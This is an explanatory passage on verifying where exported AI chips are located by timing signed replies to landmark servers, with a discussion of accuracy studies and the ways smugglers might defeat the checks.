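# Locating AI chips by signal delay: what working systems show and how they can be deceived

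## Why chip location matters and how a chip can report it

Delay-based location verification checks where a computer chip is by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can only come from nearby. Some writers call the method ping-based, after the short test message network engineers use to time a connection.

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the huge amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs for data centres, and its H100 is a common unit for counting the rest. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a leading developer may use more than 100,000 H100s to train one system. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made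 up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Governments that want to influence AI look to the hardware because accelerators are physical, scarce and made by a handful of firms, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and certain other countries since 2022. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes the aims as keeping a technological lead and limiting military uses of AI. The rules do not cover ordinary gaming GPUs, and they change over time. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), for example, discusses Washington's decision to sell China Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. To tell whether an American accelerator in a Chinese data centre is there illegally, someone therefore has to know which chip it is and what its licence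 allows.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, decides on licences before a sale. Its difficulty is diversion after the sale, when an exported chip is moved to a place or user for which it was not authorised. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that two features of the trade make diversion easier. American firms design most of the chips but have them made abroad, where US law enforcement finds diversion much harder to detect or stop. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

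*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces that chain in more detail. A few large distributors, such as Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, supply many small resellers around the world, and neither Nvidia nor the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law, but obtaining their records may be impractical without another government's help. BIS can total past shipments from licence applications and export filings, but these do not show which chips are in a given data centre today. One group of customers, the Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not require this.

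Current estimates show how little is known about chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s was smuggled to China through 2025. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. According to CFR's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), senators were still pressing Nvidia's chief executive for a number at a hearing on 3 December 2026.

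### One check, step by step

With location verification, the chip itself would supply the missing evidence. This relies on attestation, a signed statement that proves a chip's identity and state. The chip makes an ordinary digital signature using its own private key, called the identity key, which is stored inside it. The verifier holds the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check against the public key, and working out the private key from the public one is infeasible.

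Much of the later work on the subject draws on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They judged that the security modules already inside Nvidia's and AMD's chips could probably do the job after a firmware update, with no new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues give the clearest outline of a single check. With a registry added at the end, it runs like this:

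1. The server that houses the chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known location.
2. The landmark generates a random number, the challenge, sends it and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its identity key and returns the signature.
4. The landmark notes the time of arrival and verifies the signature with the chip's public key. The interval between the two times is the round-trip time, in milliseconds.
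5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a distance limit, the greatest distance at which the chip could be, by multiplying half of it by the signal's top speed.
6. The operator looks the chip up in a chip registry, a record of each controlled chip's identity, owner and permitted location, and compares.

Erich Grunewald of IAPS gives an example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, and a landmark at a known location sends it a signal. Officials can use the delay of the chip's authenticated reply to rule out that it is more than a certain distance from the landmark.

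Most accelerators cannot run such an exchange by themselves. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a design note with no named author and the same title as the think tank's study, proposes using an ordinary processor in the same server. This processor should only relay messages that the accelerator has signed, and it must be unable to copy the signing key. Each landmark would take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the shortest, since temporary congestion lengthens some trips. The system would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days.

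The challenge must be fresh, meaning unpredictable and never reused. If a landmark sent the same number every day, someone could record the chip's signature once and replay it from a computer near the landmark in a fraction of a millisecond, even with the chip on another continent. A random 128-bit number, a common length in cryptography, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody can collect all the signatures in advance. The correct signature can't be produced until the challenge reaches the identity key, so the round-trip time must include the journey to the key and back.

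Signing matters because any machine at an address can answer an ordinary ping. A quick reply proves only that some machine is close. A signature ties the timing to one particular key, but only if it covers the same challenge that the landmark timed. If the landmark verified the chip's identity first and then timed unsigned pings, another machine could answer those pings.

The check locates a key, so it locates the chip only as long as the key cannot leave the chip. O'Gara and colleagues make this a condition of the whole method. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, doubt that the condition will hold against someone with physical access, and propose identifying each GPU by peculiarities of its hardware instead. The chip's clock does not need to be trustworthy. Some versions of the protocol have the chip timestamp the message, but IAPS notes that accurate timekeeping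 on a chip creates its own security problems and that the landmark's clock can do all the timing, as in the steps above.

Step 6 depends on a registry that BIS does not yet have. Without one, the operator might learn that a key is within 300 kilometres of Singapore but not know whether it belongs there. The operator would also need the registry to identify chips that should have answered but did not. In IAPS's version, each entry would contain a unique identifier, the purchaser and the place or country of deployment. There is a rough precedent in mobile networks, which compare each handset's identity number with a list of stolen devices and refuse those that match. The hard part is keeping the entries accurate through several resales. The Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), suggested that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. CSET's *Tracking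 AI Chips* would make either BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands.

Avellar and Grunewald stress that this procedure works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage as it happens. For that stage, US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

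### Other ways of finding a chip

A chip could instead use satellite positioning to report its location. GPS is accurate to about three metres under good conditions, but its signals are faint, and data centres are full of metal and radio interference. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so they are easy to counterfeit. IAPS cites one demonstration that cost its researchers about $200, and another in which a University of Texas team drew an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting it. Receivers that resist such deception tend to need extra antennas or gyroscopes, which probably won't fit on a cutting-edge accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues are more hopeful about authenticated satellite services such as Europe's Galileo OS-NMA, at least as a supplement for data centres near a sensitive border, though the owners would have to install antennas.

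Network-address lookup needs no equipment. The operator looks up the internet address that the chip's traffic comes from in a database that maps addresses to locations. A proxy, an intermediate machine that hides the traffic's true address, can make the result wrong. Cell towers and wifi networks can place a device to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but an accelerator would typically need an antenna to pick up their signals, and their protocols have a long history of abuse. IAPS mentions a demonstrated attack, costing less than $120, on this family of methods.

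All these methods infer the chip's position from information that its holder can replace. A holder can also interfere with a timed reply, by slowing it down or by using a faster line than the public internet, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Delay measurements are less precise, though. IAPS puts their precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and on where the landmarks are.

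CSET analysts compared delay measurement with physical inspections, chips mailed in for inspection, video inspections and inventory software, asking whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurement met all four criteria. All the options are imperfect, however, and the analysts warn that the shortcomings of location verification have so far received too little attention.

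### Three different questions

A regulator may want a location check for different purposes, and a measurement that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

The least demanding question is whether a chip is outside a forbidden country. One landmark can answer it if the reply delay shows that the chip is closer to the landmark than the nearest forbidden territory is. In most of western Europe, that territory is far enough away that even a slow connection is fast enough. A landmark in Gdansk, about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, needs a very quick reply to show that a chip is outside Russia. If the reply is slow, the operator cannot rule out that the chip is in Russia, but has no proof that it is there.

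Confirming that a chip is at its declared site is a stricter test. It requires a registry entry to compare with and a landmark close to the site, and even a distance limit of 50 kilometres confirms the city but not the building. If a distant landmark receives a valid reply sooner than light could have carried it from the declared site, the chip must be somewhere else. IAPS adds that a lasting jump in a chip's usual round-trip time may mean that someone has moved it, although a change in network routing can cause the same jump.

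Finding a chip whose location nobody has declared is the hardest task. The operator must combine delay measurements from several landmarks, either by drawing a circle around each landmark and searching the area where the circles overlap, or by fitting a statistical model to the delays. Authorities might want to do this to trace stolen chips or detect a large undeclared cluster. For clusters, IAPS considers an area more than several kilometres across too coarse to be practical. Its near-term recommendation covers only checking whether a chip is in a forbidden country, a feature it thinks is worth building into chips as soon as possible. It considers several parts of general geolocation unresolved.

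None of the three is about who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Its reported location would be correct in either case.

### Who might cheat

How secure a location check must be depends on who holds the chip. IAPS uses three classes of adversary, taken from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers. Minimally adversarial actors, such as an American technology company, spend little on cheating and are very averse to discovery. Even GPS would probably be secure enough for them. Covertly adversarial actors, such as a shell company or a firm with suspicious ties to a rival government, will spend substantial sums but still want to escape detection. Openly adversarial actors, such as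 a rogue state or its intelligence services, spend very heavily and do not care whether anyone notices.

IAPS expects delay checks to deter minimally adversarial actors and probably covertly adversarial ones too, since these would struggle to fake a location consistently. Against openly adversarial actors, it expects the checks only to raise the cost of an illicit cluster and occasionally expose it when its operators make a mistake.

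The classes link an adversary's resources to its fear of discovery, but the two are not always linked. Grunewald told Transformer that shell companies in third countries simply disappear after sending the chips on. Such a company has far fewer resources than a state, but it has little reason to fear an alert that comes after it has dissolved. IAPS lists treaty verification under the openly adversarial heading, but a government that signs a treaty and then cheats would have both a state's resources and a strong wish to stay hidden, because discovery could release the other side from its own promises. That government is arguably a harder opponent than a state that cheats openly, whose missing or absurd replies would at least alert everyone else.

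## What a timed reply proves about distance

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in the glass of an optical fibre, which carries most long-distance internet traffic. The landmark's challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to return, so the signal crosses the distance between them at least twice. If d is that distance, v the signal's top speed and RTT the round-trip time, then 2d ≤ v × RTT, which gives the distance limit:

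d ≤ v × RTT / 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km at fibre speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed. A reply that takes 3 ms came from at most 300 km away if it travelled through fibre, and at most 450 km away however it travelled.

IAPS writes the formula with the one-way time, as D = T × 200, and in practice the landmark gets T by halving the round-trip time. The design note that builds on IAPS's study points out that halving assumes equal speeds in both directions, which internet routes do not always have. The distance limit still holds when the speeds differ. If the challenge takes 2 ms to arrive and the reply takes 8 ms to return, the challenge's travel time shows that the chip is at most 400 km away. Halving the 10 ms round trip gives a limit of 1,000 km, which is looser but still true. To use the tighter limit, the operator would need a trustworthy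 clock at the chip.

Real replies always take longer than the minimum. The extra time is called slack, and it includes detours, queues in network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign:

RTT = 2d / v + slack

A reply's delay is the minimum travel time for the distance plus slack, and slack is never negative. A fast reply therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one does not show that the chip is far away. A 30-millisecond round trip may mean 3,000 km of perfect cable or a badly connected building across the street from the landmark.

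### Two chips timed from Osaka

IAPS works through two hypothetical cases using real ping times between data centres, published by the company WonderNetwork. In both, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. In the first, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. In the second, it resells the chip to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The one-way times and fibre-speed limits below are IAPS's, and the other rows follow from them and the map.

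| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| One-way time to Osaka | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| Round-trip time | 9.33 ms | 48.48 ms |
| Distance limit at fibre speed | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Distance limit at vacuum speed | 1,400 km | 7,272 km |
| True distance from Osaka | about 400 km | about 1,360 km |
| Slack at fibre speed | about 5.3 ms | about 34.9 ms |

IAPS concludes from the first reading that the chip is not plausibly in China and that a regulator could leave it alone. Part of North Korea lies within 933 km of Osaka, but IAPS discounts it because the country is so poorly connected to the global internet that a reply from a chip there would be very unlikely to take under 5 ms one way, and the chip's traffic would look odd in other ways.

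The second reading gives a circle that covers most of China. The regulator can conclude only that the chip could be in China and deserves a closer look. This doesn't prove that the chip has left Japan, since a chip in Tokyo with a very poor connection could also take 48 ms to reply.

The Tokyo result rules out China only narrowly. China's north-eastern corner, near the mouth of the Tumen river, is roughly 950 km from Osaka, about 20 km beyond the distance limit, which equals 0.2 ms of round-trip time. If the limit is calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, it grows to 1,400 km and includes both that corner and Shanghai. The chip in Tokyo would then fail the same test as the diverted one.

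### Where slack comes from

Each millisecond of delay beyond the straight-line travel time raises the distance limit by 100 km at fibre speed. Straight-line travel accounts for only 4 ms of the Tokyo reading, so more than half of the 933 km limit comes from this extra delay.

Much of the extra delay comes from detours. Internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between network operators, so it may not take the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a packet sent from Moscow to its own website in New York, which might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The packet would travel 11,050 km, though the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km, and the additional 3,550 km would add nearly 18 ms each way.

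Some routes are far worse. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, and a signal in fibre can travel that far and back in about 200 ms, so a longer round trip doesn't rule out any location.

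Keeping only the shortest of about 20 measurements removes most of the delay from queues, which come and go within seconds. It doesn't remove the delay from a detour, which is usually the same for every ping. IAPS's example uses averages, so the shortest times would have given somewhat smaller circles.

Better landmark placement can shorten the detours. IAPS wants landmarks inside data centres, with as few routers as possible between them and the fibre. The design note recommends data centres with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use, because private backbone networks can add delay. It also warns that in regions with less developed infrastructure, providers may send domestic traffic abroad and back.

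### The time it takes to sign

The time a chip spends signing counts as slack, like any other delay between the challenge and the reply. Signing that takes 1 ms adds 100 km to the limit, and signing that takes 50 ms adds 5,000 km, more than the whole circle in the Shanghai example. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* therefore describes a security layer for high-value chips that signs the ping and returns it as soon as possible.

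Subtracting a typical signing time from each measurement is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than that. If the operator subtracts 5 ms but the chip's holder gets a signature in 1 ms, the calculated distance limit is 400 km too small, and a chip across a border may pass the check.

A sounder approach separates the timed exchange from the slower attestation. The chip first proves its identity with a full, untimed signature and agrees on a temporary secret with the landmark. The landmark then sends a fresh random challenge and times the chip's short reply. The chip calculates this reply from the challenge and the secret, which takes much less arithmetic than a signature. Schemes built around this kind of quick timed exchange are called distance-bounding protocols.

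The temporary secret needs the same protection as the identity key. If it is stored in the memory of the server's ordinary processor, the timing locates that processor, and the accelerator could be somewhere else. According to the design note, newer products that combine a processor and accelerator in one unit limit how far apart the two can be.

### Several landmarks

With one landmark, the chip may be anywhere inside a circle around that landmark. If the distance limits are strict, the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle, so each added landmark either shrinks the possible region or leaves it unchanged.

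Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart, with a chip halfway between them, and the timed replies show that the chip is within 600 km of each. Each landmark's circle is 1,200 km across, but the two overlap in a lens only 200 km wide and about 660 km long. A third landmark off to one side would shorten the lens. Two landmarks can together rule out a country that neither could rule out alone, if one circle excludes the country's north and the other its south. A distant landmark with a slow connection often adds nothing, because its circle already contains all the others.

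If strict circles do not overlap, a landmark's clock or recorded position is wrong, or a signal has travelled faster than the formula assumes. Slow replies to every landmark produce a very large region. AI Frontiers notes that it could span the entire globe, which would itself be a warning sign.

Some methods make better use of a claimed location. O'Gara and colleagues describe one by Abdou and colleagues, which picks the three landmarks that form the smallest triangle around the claimed position, then uses trigonometry to check whether the chip is inside that triangle. This suits a regulator with a registry, who only needs to confirm a chip's registered location.

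### Calibrated distances

The strict formula assumes a straight cable with no waiting, and hardly any connection comes close to that. Calibration replaces this assumption with measurements. The landmarks ping one another, and because the operator knows where they all are, each pair links a measured delay to a known distance. If, for example, pairs with a 10 ms round trip are nearly always within 600 km of each other, the operator can take 10 ms to mean at most 600 km, where the strict formula would give 1,000 km.

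*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), a location protocol originally built for blockchain networks, calibrates its landmarks in this way. The design note adopts the approach for AI chips, with a curve that lies above about 95% of the observed points. The curve would need regular updates, because the relation between delay and distance varies with the region, the local network and the length of the delay.

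A calibrated circle is smaller, but it will sometimes leave out the chip's true position, because about one landmark pair in twenty was farther apart than the calibration curve allows. If errors were independent, five calibrated circles would all contain the true position only 77% of the time, and ten circles only 60%. A calibrated system therefore can't simply take the overlap of all its circles and needs a way of combining them that tolerates some wrong ones. *BFT-PoLoc* is designed to keep working even when an attacker controls a fraction of the landmarks.

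According to O'Gara and colleagues, several methods assign probabilities to places instead of drawing circles. These methods base the probabilities on each landmark's past measurements and return the location with the highest combined probability. This gives a best guess for a chip that could be anywhere, but a best guess in Malaysia does not rule out that the chip is in a neighbouring country.

A strict limit can fail to clear a chip that is where it should be, but it does not clear a chip that is elsewhere, provided that the assumed top speed holds and the key is still in the chip. A calibrated limit can make both mistakes. If a chip in a forbidden country is 900 km from the landmark and has an unusually direct 10 ms connection, the 600 km reading in the example above would clear it. A calibrated limit can also fail to clear a chip that is in the right place, because landmarks sit in well-connected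 data centres and a chip behind a customer's firewall and a smaller internet provider may look farther away than it is.

### Strict limits and false alarms

The speed of light in a vacuum is the only speed limit that no cable, radio link or satellite can beat. But a test based on it can also fail chips that are where they should be. After what it calls a moderate amount of experimentation with real ping times, IAPS expected this to happen quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases. It gives no sample or list of routes, so the figure is a rough impression, and the true rate would depend heavily on where the landmarks were.

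A high rate is believable, though, because light takes one and a half times as long to travel through fibre as through a vacuum. Even a perfect fibre connection therefore gives a vacuum-speed limit one and a half times the true distance. For a chip 400 km from the landmark, the limit is at least 600 km before any slack, and each millisecond of slack adds 150 km.

The fibre-speed limit is easier to pass, but it assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Over a perfectly straight radio or laser path, a chip in Shanghai could in theory answer Osaka in 9.1 ms, slightly sooner than IAPS's chip in Tokyo. IAPS thinks such links would take a lot of effort and might not work in practice, because moving the signal between fibre and another medium takes time. It would use the vacuum speed only if the threat became more serious.

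Whichever speed the regulator chooses, it must decide how to treat slow replies. IAPS proposes a hard time limit. If a reply takes longer, the regulator treats a restricted location as still possible. O'Gara and colleagues likewise suggest assuming the worst when the measurements cannot exclude a restricted place. Under this rule a smuggler gains nothing by delaying replies, but every operator with a poor connection also comes under suspicion. O'Gara and colleagues list reducing false alarms among the open research questions, since false alarms could disrupt legitimate users.

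How much this matters depends on what follows a failed check. CSET would use physical inspections to follow up leads from a ping-based system. Suppose one site in 100 holds diverted chips and all such sites fail the check. If half of the legitimate sites also fail, only about 2% of the failed sites hold diverted chips, compared with 1% of sites picked at random. If 5% of the legitimate sites fail, the share rises to about 17%, or one in six.

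Repeated checks would filter out failures caused by temporary congestion, but a site with a permanently indirect connection would keep failing. Chips in one data centre usually share that connection, so they would tend to fail together. A regulator could resolve thousands of alarms with one inspection, or by adding one landmark nearby.

### Where the landmarks have to be

IAPS expresses the requirement as a coverage condition, min(‖L − R‖) > D. Here L is a location, R stands for every restricted location and D is the distance limit. When L is the landmark, at the centre of the circle, the condition means that the landmark must be farther from the nearest restricted territory than the distance limit. Turned around, it gives the longest round trip that can still rule out a particular place:

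| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Longest round trip, fibre speed | Longest round trip, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad exclave | about 100 km | 1.0 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | about 600 km | 6.0 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Osaka | Nearest part of China | about 950 km | 9.5 ms | 6.3 ms |

Straight-line travel between Osaka and a chip in Tokyo takes up 4 ms of the 9.5 ms allowance, leaving 5.5 ms for slack. A landmark in Tokyo would leave almost 11 ms, because the chip would be nearby and China is slightly farther from Tokyo than from Osaka.

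A chip's distance from a border limits how much slack the timing can have, however the landmarks are arranged. To exclude the nearest point across the border, at least one landmark's circle must stop short of it. That point can be farther from the landmark than the chip is, but only by at most the distance from the chip to the border. At fibre speed, the slack in that landmark's measurement must therefore be less than 1 ms for every 100 km between the chip and the border. A chip 100 km from the border has under a millisecond for detours, queues and signing combined. For such sites, the design note suggests denser landmarks, which at least shorten the detours.

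IAPS estimates that several landmarks each would probably be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which it considers far enough from restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, one landmark might cover only a single large city or a small region. The estimated total is several dozen at most. Avellar and Grunewald would place landmarks in or near the major data-centre hubs, with dense networks close to countries where the risk of diversion is high.

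Other sources give larger numbers of landmarks. AI Frontiers refers to research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500, and the design note cites experiments with 80 in Europe and 450 in the United States. Those systems estimate where a device is, whereas IAPS's several dozen landmarks only have to show that it is outside a restricted country.

IAPS calls its landmark count an initial investigation, and its worked examples assume that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum instead reduces each landmark's reach by at least a third and the area it covers by more than half, so the regions near restricted borders would need at least twice as many landmarks. If the regulator also wanted to confirm declared sites, the total would depend on how many cities host AI data centres.

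## How accurate delay measurements are on the real internet

Proposals to locate AI chips by signal delay take their accuracy figures from studies of ordinary computers. The design note relies mainly on three, with measurements from 2013, 2021 and 2024. The researchers wanted to check the locations of web users, machines in an anonymity network and participants in blockchains. Like a chip regulator, they had to deal with owners who may have a reason to lie about where their machines are.

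### How far off the estimates are

*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) located the nodes of Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through many independently run machines. Such a network has no trusted landmark servers, so the nodes time one another. Each node publishes its claimed location. A fresh random number determines which several dozen other nodes serve as its references, so dishonest nodes cannot choose who times them. The two nodes in each pair ping each other 200 times and keep the shortest round-trip time in each direction.

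Anyone can then calculate a node's position from the published times. The software averages the times for the two directions and uses a curve fitted to 1.8 million earlier measurements to convert the average into a likely distance. It starts from a guessed position and adjusts it until its distances to the references match these estimates as closely as possible. To name a country, the software draws a fibre-speed circle around each reference and lays a grid over the area where the circles overlap. It scores each grid point by how well it fits the measured times and picks the country whose points have the highest total score.

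Nym shipped a simplified version with its node software in May 2021. Of the network's 7,469 nodes, 3,460 had upgraded and reported a town that the researchers could find in a list of cities. The accuracy figures come from 943 of these, all in Europe. The median error was 60 km, but some much larger errors raised the average to 178 km. Part of the error may come from the operators' reports, because the researchers had no independent record of where the nodes were and took the centre of each reported town as the true position.

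The system can partly separate good estimates from bad ones. It gives each node a confidence score equal to the share of its references whose times are neither too fast for fibre nor implausibly slow. The two thirds of nodes above the chosen threshold had a median error of 55 km, compared with 256 km for the rest. A chip regulator could use a similar score to decide which sites need another landmark before anyone accuses their owners.

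An error of 60 km matters much more near a border than in the middle of a large country. In a simulation with 1,000 nodes in 15 European countries, the median error was 103 km and the system identified the right country 92% of the time. Kohls and Diaz report only distance errors for the live network.

*BFT-PoLoc* calculates the greatest distance, in any direction, that could separate a device's true location from its claimed one. This is closer to what a regulator would ask than a best guess of the location. The researchers call this distance the uncertainty, and they measured it for 450 devices in the United States on RIPE Atlas, a global network of small measurement probes hosted by volunteers. They first used 22 landmarks in commercial cloud data centres, then 37, and later used 450 RIPE Atlas probes as landmarks instead. The design note took its rule of keeping the shortest of 20 measurements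 from *BFT-PoLoc*.

| Landmarks | Devices with an uncertainty under 100 km | Devices with an uncertainty under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

The design note cites this test as showing a precision of about 100 km, but fewer than half of the devices reached that even with 450 landmarks. The note says export control needs precision of tens to low hundreds of kilometres. An uncertainty of 1,000 km would be too large for a site in Osaka, since the nearest part of China is about 950 km away.

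The US test also shows how much precision is lost by using strict distance limits. With 450 landmarks, the calibrated curves of *BFT-PoLoc* kept the uncertainty below 1,000 km for about 95% of devices. An older calibration method, which fits a straight line to each landmark's measurements, achieved this for about 85%. The plain fibre-speed formula achieved it for only about 67%, even with this many landmarks in a well-connected country. IAPS had the impression that more than half of honest chips might fail a test based on vacuum-speed limits. The US result makes this more plausible, although the two tests are not the same.

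### How often false claims get through

In *CPV*, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot present Client Presence Verification, the triangle check that O'Gara and colleagues describe. It gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a user is inside a permitted region. They designed it for services that must know this, such as streaming and online gambling.

Three landmarks surround the claimed location. The client, meaning the user's device, forms a smaller triangle with each pair of landmarks. If the client is inside the large triangle, the areas of the three smaller ones add up to the area of the large one. If it is outside, they add up to more. The system uses delays as the lengths of the sides, counting 1 ms as 1 km, because only the proportions matter. It repeats the comparison up to 600 times and accepts the client if the areas match within a tolerance often enough.

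The method also estimates the delay in the faster direction on each path, rather than halving the round trip. Each landmark sends the client a signed timestamp, which the client forwards to all three landmarks. The landmarks calculate the estimate from the arrival times, without having to trust the client's clock. The two directions often differ a lot. Across 80 pairs of landmarks, the faster direction took less than three quarters as long as the slower one in 55% of cases, and less than half as long in 13%.

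In April 2013 the researchers tested the system on 80 machines in the United States and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a shared research network. They formed 34 triangles, the smallest about the size of Maryland and the largest about the size of Spain. For each triangle, every other machine claimed to be at the centre. The system wrongly rejected 12–13% of the 146 claims from machines inside the triangle and wrongly accepted 7–9% of the 2,301 claims from machines outside it.

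Many of the false rejections involved machines near an edge of the triangle. When Abdou and colleagues left out honest clients closer to an edge than a tenth of its length, false rejections fell to 2% and false acceptances to about 1%. Only about 50 honest clients remained, judging by the published percentages, so 2% is a single machine. The researchers also chose the tolerance and the acceptance threshold for each triangle knowing which machines were inside, so these error rates are the best the system could have achieved on this data. It would probably do worse on new machines.

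The system rejected 97% of the 1,803 false claims from machines more than 200 km from where they claimed to be, but it did much worse with nearer machines. About 500 false claims came from those, and if the overall error rate comes from the same settings, the system accepted between a fifth and a third of them.

*BFT-PoLoc* reports a similar test of 206 devices in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico that were falsely claimed to be in the mainland United States. Every one had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so a regulator who rejected any device above that figure would have caught them all. The same rule would also have rejected 5% of American devices with true location claims when 450 landmarks were used, 15% with 37 and 20% with 22. Raising the threshold to 1,500 km cut the wrong rejections with 450 landmarks to 2%, but let one in ten false claims pass.

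### When some of the timing machines are dishonest

The nodes that measure delay in Nym may be dishonest. A malicious node may claim a false location and report times to match. Two malicious nodes paired together can agree to report any delay, but a malicious node paired with an honest one can delay its replies and cannot send them before the ping arrives.

Kohls and Diaz simulated this with 1,000 nodes in Europe. With 50 malicious nodes and no confidence score, between a third and a half of the false claims succeeded. Once the system rejected nodes with low scores, none succeeded until malicious nodes made up 30% of the network, when three of 300 did. False measurements also lowered honest nodes' scores, so the system wrongly rejected 23 of 800 honest nodes when 20% of the network was malicious, and 105 of 700 at 30%. The researchers therefore estimated that the system can tolerate about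 20% malicious nodes. They did not test this on the live network.

*BFT-PoLoc* limits the influence of dishonest landmarks by discarding extreme values at two stages. During calibration, it drops the measurements with the most distance per millisecond, because a landmark that claims to be farther away than it is would raise the curve and make every device harder to place. When it locates a device, it looks at each compass direction in turn and discards as many of the tightest limits as there might be dishonest landmarks. The tightest remaining limit sets the boundary. The device must be inside that boundary as long as the share of dishonest landmarks stays below the assumed level and honest landmarks never underestimate a distance.

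This protection loses useful information, because the tightest limits are the most informative when the landmarks behind them are honest. In the American test, the system tolerated only 2% dishonest landmarks, or nine out of 450, with a 12% error rate in classifying false claims. The researchers suggest that it might tolerate up to 10% if it ignored a 60-degree sector around the direction of greatest uncertainty. That would be risky for export control, because the ignored sector could face a restricted country.

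A chip regulator would be in a better position than either network, because it could choose who runs the landmarks. CSET recommends a trusted third party, certified by BIS, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. The tolerance figures would then matter mainly if an attacker took over some of the landmarks.

### Why the results differ by region

Adding more landmarks improved the American results, and *BFT-PoLoc* attributes much of the gain to the greater variety of internet providers among them. Signals between a landmark and a target two streets apart may travel through another city if that is where their providers exchange traffic. The paper gives such poor connections as the reason that uncertainty stayed above 1,000 km for 5% of devices.

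Because of indirect routes, the same delay can correspond to different distances in different places. In one landmark's calibration data, a round trip of 30 ms corresponded to distances from about 400 to 1,500 km. Kohls and Diaz cite effective internet speeds between 22% and 67% of the speed of light, so each millisecond of round-trip time may represent 33 to 100 km. They also found that signals travel more slowly and less predictably over short distances than over long ones, relative to the distance covered. This is a problem for chip verification, where the hardest cases are sites near a border.

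Small countries are easy to confuse. In the European simulation, the system placed Dutch nodes in Belgium 21% of the time and Slovak nodes in Hungary 18% of the time, but it placed French nodes in Belgium only 7% of the time.

The position of the references also matters. Extra delays from opposite directions tend to cancel out when the references surround a node, but if the references are all on one side, any extra delay pushes the estimate away from them. References were on one side only in 95% of the failed checks on nodes in Spain, at the south-western corner of the test area, and in about 20% of those in Romania, which is more central. Locating chips in South Korea could pose a similar problem. If all the references were in South Korea or to its south and east, a best-fit estimate would tend to put a chip too far north-west, towards North Korea and China. Adding more references in Japan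 would not correct this, but adding one very close to the chip would.

China's hierarchical network and its internet filtering system, the Great Firewall, may cause long delays or unexpected routes, according to the design note. The note argues that this mainly makes it harder to locate chips precisely inside China, and that a regulator could still notice that a chip had left a permitted country. That is reasonable for export control, which only requires showing that a chip is outside China, but less reassuring for anyone who needs to confirm a declared site in China.

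All the field results above come from North America and Europe, so they don't provide error rates for Malaysia, Singapore or the Gulf states. Accuracy there depends heavily on local routing and on whether providers exchange traffic inside the country. According to the design note, accuracy in permitted countries still needs to be tested empirically.

### From test machines to AI chips

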